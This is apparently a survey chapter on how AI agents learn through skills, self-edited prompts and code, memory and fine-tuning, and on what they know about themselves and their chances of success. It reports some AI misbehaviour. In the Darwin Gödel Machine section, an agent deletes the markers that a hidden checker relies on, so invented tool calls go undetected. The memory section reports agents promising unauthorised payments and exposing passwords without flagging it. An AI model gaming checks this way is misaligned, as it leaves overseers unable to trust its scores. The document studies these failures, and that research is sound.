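A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), its main file, usually called SKILL.md, typically contains a note on when the skill applies, the steps to follow, and checks that show whether the work succeeded. A skill may also include scripts and examples. Once the harness has loaded a skill into the context, the skill can influence everything from the agent's plan to its decision to stop.

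Skills help a good deal when experts write them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had prepared. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points), probably because models learn more of the procedures used in mathematics and operations research during training. With three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task.

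| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with experts' skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. In some runs the agent never found the files it had written. In others, writing them took effort away from the task, or the files contained errors stated as fact.

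*SkillAxe* (2026) reports the opposite. An Excel assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 16.0% of its tests without skills and 52.0% with a library of 69 skills that the same model had written. A tidier library of 22 skills did equally well. The two results probably differ because in SkillsBench the model wrote skills for a task it had not yet tried, whereas in SkillAxe it wrote them from a set of training tasks, which presumably resembled the test.

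Agents can have trouble choosing skills as their library grows. Each SkillsBench task comes with its own skills, so agents usually find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents search a large collection instead. Pass rates fell because the agents struggled to tell which skills were worth loading and often retrieved noisy ones. Skills still provided some benefit. With a step that refined the retrieved skills, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents.

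### Rewriting its own prompt

The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, is in the context at every step, while a memory or skill may enter only occasionally. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 an empty system prompt and the tools to rewrite it. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model did nine runs. In three it was free to choose what to do, in three it had to make itself happier, and in three it had to make itself better.

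When an agent stopped depended mainly on its model. Both Claude models stopped in every run, and Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. In another, which Stroganov extended by hand, it was still adding items such as crisis de-escalation frameworks at round 101. Grok-4 stopped when told to be happier or to do as it liked, but not when told to improve. These differences were in propensity, not capability, since every model had a tool for declaring that it was done.

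All six models wrote about honesty, clarity and curiosity in their prompts, and these values remained after 100 rounds of changes. This is mildly reassuring at best because, as Stroganov acknowledges, this part of the study measures the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

### Rewriting its own code

The best-known agent that edits its own harness is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent, so the researchers tested the changes instead. They started with one simple coding agent, built around a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the following steps 80 times.

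1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
2. The system examines the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

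Zhang and colleagues call this self-modification. On the narrow definition it is harness editing, because the model's weights never changed.

The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace a single passage. They could also make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The table compares the first agent with the best one found. Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages.

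| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Full Polyglot benchmark, with o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, after a switch to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, after a switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

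Some of the improvement was specific to the test tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, whereas the first agent scored about the same on both. Most of the improvement was general, since the new code also helped with models and benchmarks not used in the search. How much it helped depended on the model's weights. The same code raised o3-mini's score by 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 40, evidently because the original harness had been limiting Claude's performance.

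The agents' own improvement also contributed to the result, since progress soon tapered off when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every change. But the full method was slow, taking about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench.

A separate run of 150 rounds produced a clear case of cheating. In very long contexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without calling anything. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. Their harness added special markers to the record of each real tool call. A checker hidden from the agents looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers and got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, because the checker no longer had any markers to find. The model could still invent tool calls. The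 best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

This broke the instruction not to change the markers, though it may not have been an attempt to deceive. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which is ordinary tidying, and the search selects on scores, so it would have rewarded the change whatever the reason. But Zhang and colleagues also saw more cheating when agents could read the checker's code, so accident is unlikely to explain all of it.

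Newer systems let the agent change more of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the program that chose parents and ran the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited.

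### Fine-tuning another model

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell it as a service, so an agent with an account can order a changed copy of a model without handling the weight files. In April 2026, researchers described an experiment that tested whether a persona, a character that a model adopts under a system prompt, could direct its own transfer to other models through fine-tuning.

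Researchers took an "awakened" AI persona from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations, adjusting its weights to favour the character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the persona what a successor should preserve, and turned the answers into a specification of topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid. The two models produced 50 conversations that fit this specification, and the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4o on only those 50.

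To see how much of the persona was in the weights, the researchers removed the system prompt and had each model rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2. The score is the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. It was −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o, +0.88 after the researchers' own training, and +1.38 after the training that the persona had directed. The same 50 conversations had little effect on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from +0.25 to +0.42.

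A second test gives only weak evidence that the new models had taken on the persona's character. The original persona saw pairs of answers, one its own and one from a copy, and tried to pick its own. It was right 29 times out of 50 against the new GPT-4o and 26 times against the new Llama, which is no better than chance. But both copies were using the persona's system prompt. Without the prompt, it told the GPT-4o copy apart 49 times out of 50. The persona was also a poor judge, choosing its own answer only 11 times against an ordinary GPT-4o given only the prompt. The experiment shows that a persona can choose training data that changes another model's stated preferences, but most of the recognisable character still came from the prompt.

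The original model's weights stayed as they were, so this was not self-modification, and the researchers had to supply the tools and the access.

### Research on a successor

Agents also do some of the research that goes into new models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of that work, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The tested model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks cover problems such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

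The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per attempt against $9,123 for the experts. This efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because late improvements to a solution usually take far more computing than early ones. A model that finishes slightly ahead of another may therefore have passed the other's final score many hours earlier.

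Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the result reflects the tasks more than a shortcoming of AI. Judging evidence was a clearer weakness. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored differences smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks less well defined by withholding the scoring method, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also does not test the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the harder part of research.

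An agent that runs experiments to help build another model does not change its own weights, however good the experiments are. The results help the agent only while they remain in its context or notes. The lasting benefit goes to the other model, which someone still has to train and deploy. Developers can examine that model before they release it, and it may not behave like the agent that helped build it.

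The distinction offers less protection over several generations of agents. A company whose agents help to build better agents has a self-improving process, even if no single agent changes its own weights. Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which seems right for a trend based on eight small, tidy tasks.

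### Can stored text replace learning in the weights?

Some researchers count both note-taking and training as learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines an agent's learning as an update to its stored memories and skills, to its weights, or to both. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents keep making the same errors and cannot reliably improve over long deployments. It proposes better memory management as the remedy.

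One argument for changing an agent's text instead of its weights is that the gains can be large. Written skills raised the Excel assistant's pass rate by 36 points, while reinforcement learning added 26 points to Qwen3.5-9B's score on search questions, though the tests are too different to compare directly. People can also read the text and undo changes to it, and a skill written for one model can work with another.

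There are three main objections. First, the context is limited, so the harness has to select from a large store, and agents choose badly. Second, summaries lose information, and repeated summarizing can distort what remains. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mild user preference that grows stronger with each rewriting until the agent acts against what the user wanted. Third, skills do not consolidate. Even after following a procedure a hundred times, when a person would no longer need the manual, an agent with fixed weights has to read the file again, which takes as much computation as it did the first time.

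*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) analysed how skills work and found that 65.7% of cases involved giving the agent a stable procedure to follow, while only 4.5% involved supplying facts it lacked. Skills also beat workflow memory, a record of the steps taken in past tasks, by about 6 points. Text seems to help mostly by making a model more consistent at work it can already do. That fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose creators consider it inherently limited by the model inside it. Stored text looks like a good substitute for training when someone can write the lesson down and the harness can find it again, but it is a poor one for abilities that a note can hardly supply, such as reading a screenshot accurately.

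There is little evidence on long deployments, however. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that earlier studies of learning with frozen weights reported success in single trials but did not measure reliability across repeated trials.

### When memory makes an agent less safe

Developers test a model with particular weights, but its users may run it with a memory that grows for months. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. An office assistant handles two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a colleague £25,000. It saves a summary that says European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which nobody authorised.

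Counting such failures over time doesn't show that memory causes them. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on an old mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, even a version with no memory accumulated violations, partly because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and asked the agent the same questions with each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from its stored memory.

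The researchers tested eight memory designs. Violations generally rose as the memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% of the test questions for the worst designs on simulated medical and university office work. A design that kept only recent exchanges stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. The worst designs searched the whole history for similar material or relied on summaries, features that also make a memory useful. Shuffling the order of past exchanges didn't remove the trend, so the accumulated content was the main cause. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that had already caused a failure in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same rise from a lower level.

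In one test scenario, an OpenClaw agent saves a note on how to run a health check and later follows it in a way that exposes passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept such notes fixed and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer conversations to the agent's memory. They tested four models on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, and violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, with its weights unchanged. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 test workflows.

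Stored preferences and skills can also affect tasks other than the ones they came from. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every model tested use its tools worse, while neutral memories did little harm. A small share of biased entries could have nearly the full effect. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a repair rule learned from one type of programming error may enter the prompts for unrelated tasks through a shared memory. These problems can arise without an attacker. A later section covers attacks that plant text in an agent's memory.

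*Agent Drift* (2026) calls the feedback through shared memory an implicit self-modification of the agent's operating context. This feedback makes fixed weights less reassuring than they might seem, even though it is not self-modification in the narrow sense. A safety test on a newly installed agent covers the weights with an empty memory, so the result may no longer hold after the agent has accumulated three months of notes.

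One possible safeguard is to check what the agent retrieves before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% of the violations in the medical simulation and 98% in the university one. When the monitor raises an alarm, the harness can remove the suspect memories or have the model answer without any. But the monitor's combined accuracy scores imply that around half of its alarms were false, so the agent would often lose memories it could have used safely.

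## What an agent knows about itself

An agent that grows less safe as its memory fills would be easier to manage if it could notice and report the change. Its ability to do so depends on its self-knowledge, the accurate information it has about itself. There are five kinds of self-knowledge, and an agent can have one without the others. For example, a model may state its own name correctly but be badly wrong about how often it gives in to an insistent user.

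| Self-knowledge of | Example question | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and deployment | Which model am I, and which accounts can I use? | Most training text is older than the model, and the prompt may not supply the rest |
| Knowledge | Can I answer this without searching? | A wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one |
| Habits | How often do I back down when a user objects? | A habit shows up across many conversations, and the model has only one in its context |
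| Internal states | What is my computation doing now? | A report about the computation need not depend on it |
| Abilities | Can I finish this job? | The answer also depends on the harness, the tools and the budget |

Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on whether language models have it and found conflicting results and no agreed definition. Distinguishing the five kinds resolves some of the conflict.

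### Where the limits come from

Most of a model's training text predates the model, so any language models it describes are usually earlier ones. In an example from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address. The model invented code that called a language model much like itself, presumably because its training text contained enough about OpenAI for a plausible guess. *Taken out of context* (2023) points out that training text may also include the output of other language models and transcripts of tests on similar ones, which would help a model work out what kind of system it is. Developers can add a model's name later. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests that when a model correctly states that it is GPT-4o, the fact probably came from fine-tuning data or the prompt.

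A model can get facts about its current deployment, such as which folder it may write to, only from its context. Training cannot supply them, because they can change after training and the same weights may be running in thousands of different set-ups at once.

The model's weights determine every answer, but no step in computing an answer converts them into text the model could read. Opening the weight file with a tool doesn't help much, because the agent, like a person, can make little sense of the numbers.

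The last limit applies to everything an agent reports about itself. If a user asks why it deleted a file, the reply is another draw from the policy π, with the question now in the context, and may have little to do with the calculation that led to the deletion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

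### Which model it is, and where it is running

The best-known test of what a model knows about itself is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests both question answering and instruction following. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about oneself, as well as drawing conclusions about one's situation and acting on them. For example, a model might recognise a test and change its answers (a later section covers this).

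Models can learn such facts from description alone. The same survey reports an experiment in which models passed a test after fine-tuning on a description of it, with no worked examples. A model could therefore learn about its own evaluation from documents that happen to be in its training data.

### Whether it needs to look something up

An agent that misjudges its own knowledge will either guess when it should search or search for things it already knows. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAware, a benchmark that measures both mistakes. One example asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. The model should know the capital but has to look up the weather.

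KAware contains 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 need tools throughout, 368 need them for only some parts, and 398, such as translating or summarising, need none. The researchers tested 18 models on the tasks under two conditions. In one, the model could not act and had to name the tools it would need. In the other, it worked normally and the researchers recorded which tools it called.

When a task needed tools throughout, every model scored above 96% at naming them. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that asks for any tool that looks relevant would also score well. The tasks that need no tool are more informative:

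| Model | Judged that it needed no tool | Used no tool | Passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

On 39% of these tasks, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed no tool but still called one when tools were available. So part of the problem is that models often fail to act on correct information they have about themselves.

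The unnecessary calls may not do much harm beyond their cost. Of the five models in the table, GPT-5 most often refrained from calling tools, and it passed the fewest tasks. The benchmark also gives every model the same labels, based on whether a task involves things like live data, private accounts or heavy computation. It therefore tests a model's knowledge of what language models in general can do, and a model could score perfectly without recognising which particular facts it lacks. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that models invent facts with high certainty, and KAware would mostly fail to detect this.

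### How it tends to behave

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. A typical question showed the model a sequence of animals and asked what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the sequence. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked it to continue the sequence and checked its prediction against the result.

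Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap. After further fine-tuning that changed GPT-4o's behaviour but included no questions about itself, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

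Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally simulates the start of its answer and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why it failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write, because it cannot run through a whole review before producing its first token. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve results on the Situational Awareness Dataset, except on one task about predicting tokens.

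In a second line of work, begun in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a particular habit, such as choosing risky options, and then asked the models about it. The models could describe the habit, according to Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds that models do this only sometimes unless developers train them to. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learn to report a behaviour accurately much later in training than they learn the behaviour itself.

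In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a model the ability to describe its own learned behaviour by making a very small addition to its weights. They reproduced most of the effect by adding a single pattern to the model's internal computation. The patterns for different tasks were independent, so a model that can describe its tendency to take risks may be unable to describe its other tendencies. The description might even be a side effect of the tendency, if training that makes risky choices more likely also makes the word "risky" more likely.

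The most demanding test gives much worse results. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 model set-ups from six companies behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. It then compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would behave worst, scoring each by correlation, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect.

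| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
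| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and very little knowledge of their own tendencies. Using "you" and "your" in the questions made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest models predicted their own behaviour no better than small ones did, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

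This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, who asked about a single short answer that the model could compute on the spot. How often a model gives in to pressure is a fact about thousands of conversations, so the model can't work it out in a single calculation. Facts of this second kind are usually the ones that matter for safety. Training a model on its own record has another drawback. The training also changes the model's behaviour, so the model partly learns to describe how it used to behave.

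### What is happening inside it

While a model processes a context, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations differ for every input, and researchers can alter them without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) altered them to test whether a model's reports about its internal states depend on those states, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

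1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer, or stage, of the calculation.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the word, and then names the word correctly.

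The last condition matters because a model that had already started talking about bread could work out the answer by reading its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

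Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Three out of four of its wrong guesses were "apple." When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. The model seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept. Some of the detections are doubtful, because at one of the settings where the effect looked most genuine, injections led Qwen to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

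*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. Some components respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The circuit is missing before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also led to false alarms in 7.3% of trials. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found models whose output probabilities reflected an injection even though the models denied it when asked. A denial may therefore come from a trained propensity to disclaim inner states rather than from a lack of information.

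The main objection, made in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), is that Lindsey's test cannot distinguish a model that detects changes to its activations from one that only detects something unusual, because both conditions occur in exactly the same trials. The paper added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, while its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. They still could not reliably tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulated text. The paper compares this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold. The program's reports would be accurate, but it would not be examining its own states in any interesting sense.

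Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that a model may need little to report correctly on its own activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the activations identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was at chance (11.1%). By the end of this training, the model reached 89.6%. But the classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights, so the alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find.

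On the other side, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where, and favours a "functional metacognitive interpretation". A general detector of disturbances would fit both this result and Singh and colleagues' objection. The evidence supports the view that at least some models have a real internal signal that something is off. It gives no reason to trust an agent's account of why it took an action, because explaining an action accurately requires far more than noticing a large artificial disturbance. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

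### What tools can and cannot add

Tools supply some of what the weights lack. An agent can read the documentation for its own model, list the files and programs it has access to, or search the logs of earlier sessions. If it doesn't know whether it may write to a folder, it can try. Trials are especially useful for judging abilities, because these depend partly on the harness, and a model has no way to work out its effect by reflection. (The next section covers how well agents predict their own success.)

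Documentation is useful to an agent only if it knows which model it is, and a wrong name in the prompt would lead it to read about a different model. An agent in a sandbox can run commands to inspect its environment, but their output may not show whether anybody reads its logs or whether the customer records it is working with belong to real people.

Records of past behaviour improve predictions, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that they help an outside reader at least as much as the agent. In their trial runs, which used invented scenarios resembling the real test, each model's behaviour correlated with its behaviour in the test at only 0.14 on average, though at 0.56 in a set of scenarios about agents acting against their operators. Rare behaviour is even harder to predict from trials. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 100 trials all miss it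 is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

None of these methods lets an agent observe its current computation. An open-weight agent could, in principle, run a classifier like Rubin and colleagues' on a second copy of its model, and might learn things that the model cannot report. But it would be studying itself from the outside, as a human researcher would, and would still have to interpret the measurements.

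## How well an agent predicts its own success, and what follows

In ordinary work, an agent needs knowledge of its own abilities more often than any other kind of self-knowledge. It needs this knowledge to decide whether to attempt a job and, once it has started, whether to continue, ask for help or stop. Researchers test this knowledge by asking a model to estimate its chance of success and comparing the estimates with the results.

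### Scoring a prediction

Suppose an agent gives these estimates for four tasks.

| Task | Predicted chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success |
| B | 80% | Failure |
| C | 70% | Success |
| D | 60% | Failure |

The agent predicts a 75% chance of success on average but succeeds half the time, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A well-calibrated agent's success rate matches its predictions at every level of confidence. For example, it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success.

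Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which tasks that succeed get higher estimates than tasks that fail. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Here the agent correctly ranks A above B, A above D and C above D, but wrongly ranks B above C. It gets three of the four pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

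If the agent lowered every estimate by 25 points, its overconfidence would disappear and its AUROC would still be 0.75. An agent that answered 50% every time would also have no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its estimates would be useless for choosing between tasks. The Brier score is sensitive to both kinds of error because it is the average squared gap between the estimate and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent in the table scores 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

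### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated their chance of solving each one, without trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but most of them still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend with capability. The researchers had to switch off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in hidden text before estimating. The results may therefore understate how well models can predict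 their success when they can reason first.

The second experiment added money. A model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned one dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Each task came either from a set that every model had solved or from a set that every model had failed. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of the two types, so half of all the tasks came from each set. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect self-prediction would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context.

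The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure, and their profits rose substantially over the nine contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, the ideal share. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater capability did not guarantee better learning. No model lowered its average prediction all the way to 50%.

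Sonnet 3.5 had some ability to tell good contracts from bad ones from the start, and this ability did not improve. It was of no use while the model accepted nearly every contract, but it began to improve the model's results once the model became more selective. The prompt included a helpful hint that failing after accepting a contract was a sign of overconfidence. An agent without that hint might learn less.

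Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions almost always matched their stated estimates, in that a model accepted a contract when its estimate was above some threshold and declined when it was below. All the models were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more contracts. Their decisions made sense given their estimates, and the losses came from the estimates themselves.

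In the third experiment, models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success again after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates on tasks they would solve, which improved their discrimination early on. But they also slowly raised their estimates on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their discrimination had fallen below its starting level. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

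### Before, during and after a hard task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success. It gave estimates before the work, with only the task and the original code; partway through, with the record so far; and afterwards, with the finished change. The table gives the average estimates.

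| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimating copy's confidence fell during the work, then jumped when it saw a finished change. Estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the fall was almost useless for spotting a failure in progress, even though it looks like growing realism. For Opus 4.5, estimates fell below the true success rate. Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in the Sonnet models, perhaps because the working agent in their experiment judged its own progress, while here a fresh copy read another agent's half-finished work.

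A finished change can mislead because it looks plausible. For a problem in the web browser qutebrowser, one copy of the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, since the agent would need to know an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. Afterwards, another copy saw neat code and estimated 82%, but the change failed.

Asking the copy to find bugs before it gave an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. On a change to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, the ordinary reviewer judged a one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave it a 25% chance, and the change did fail. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on changes that failed, which suggests that the search found real problems. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction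 lowered estimates for good and bad changes almost equally (by 11 and 12 points). A simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than the search for bugs. The search also cost about twice as much per task, 52 cents against 23.

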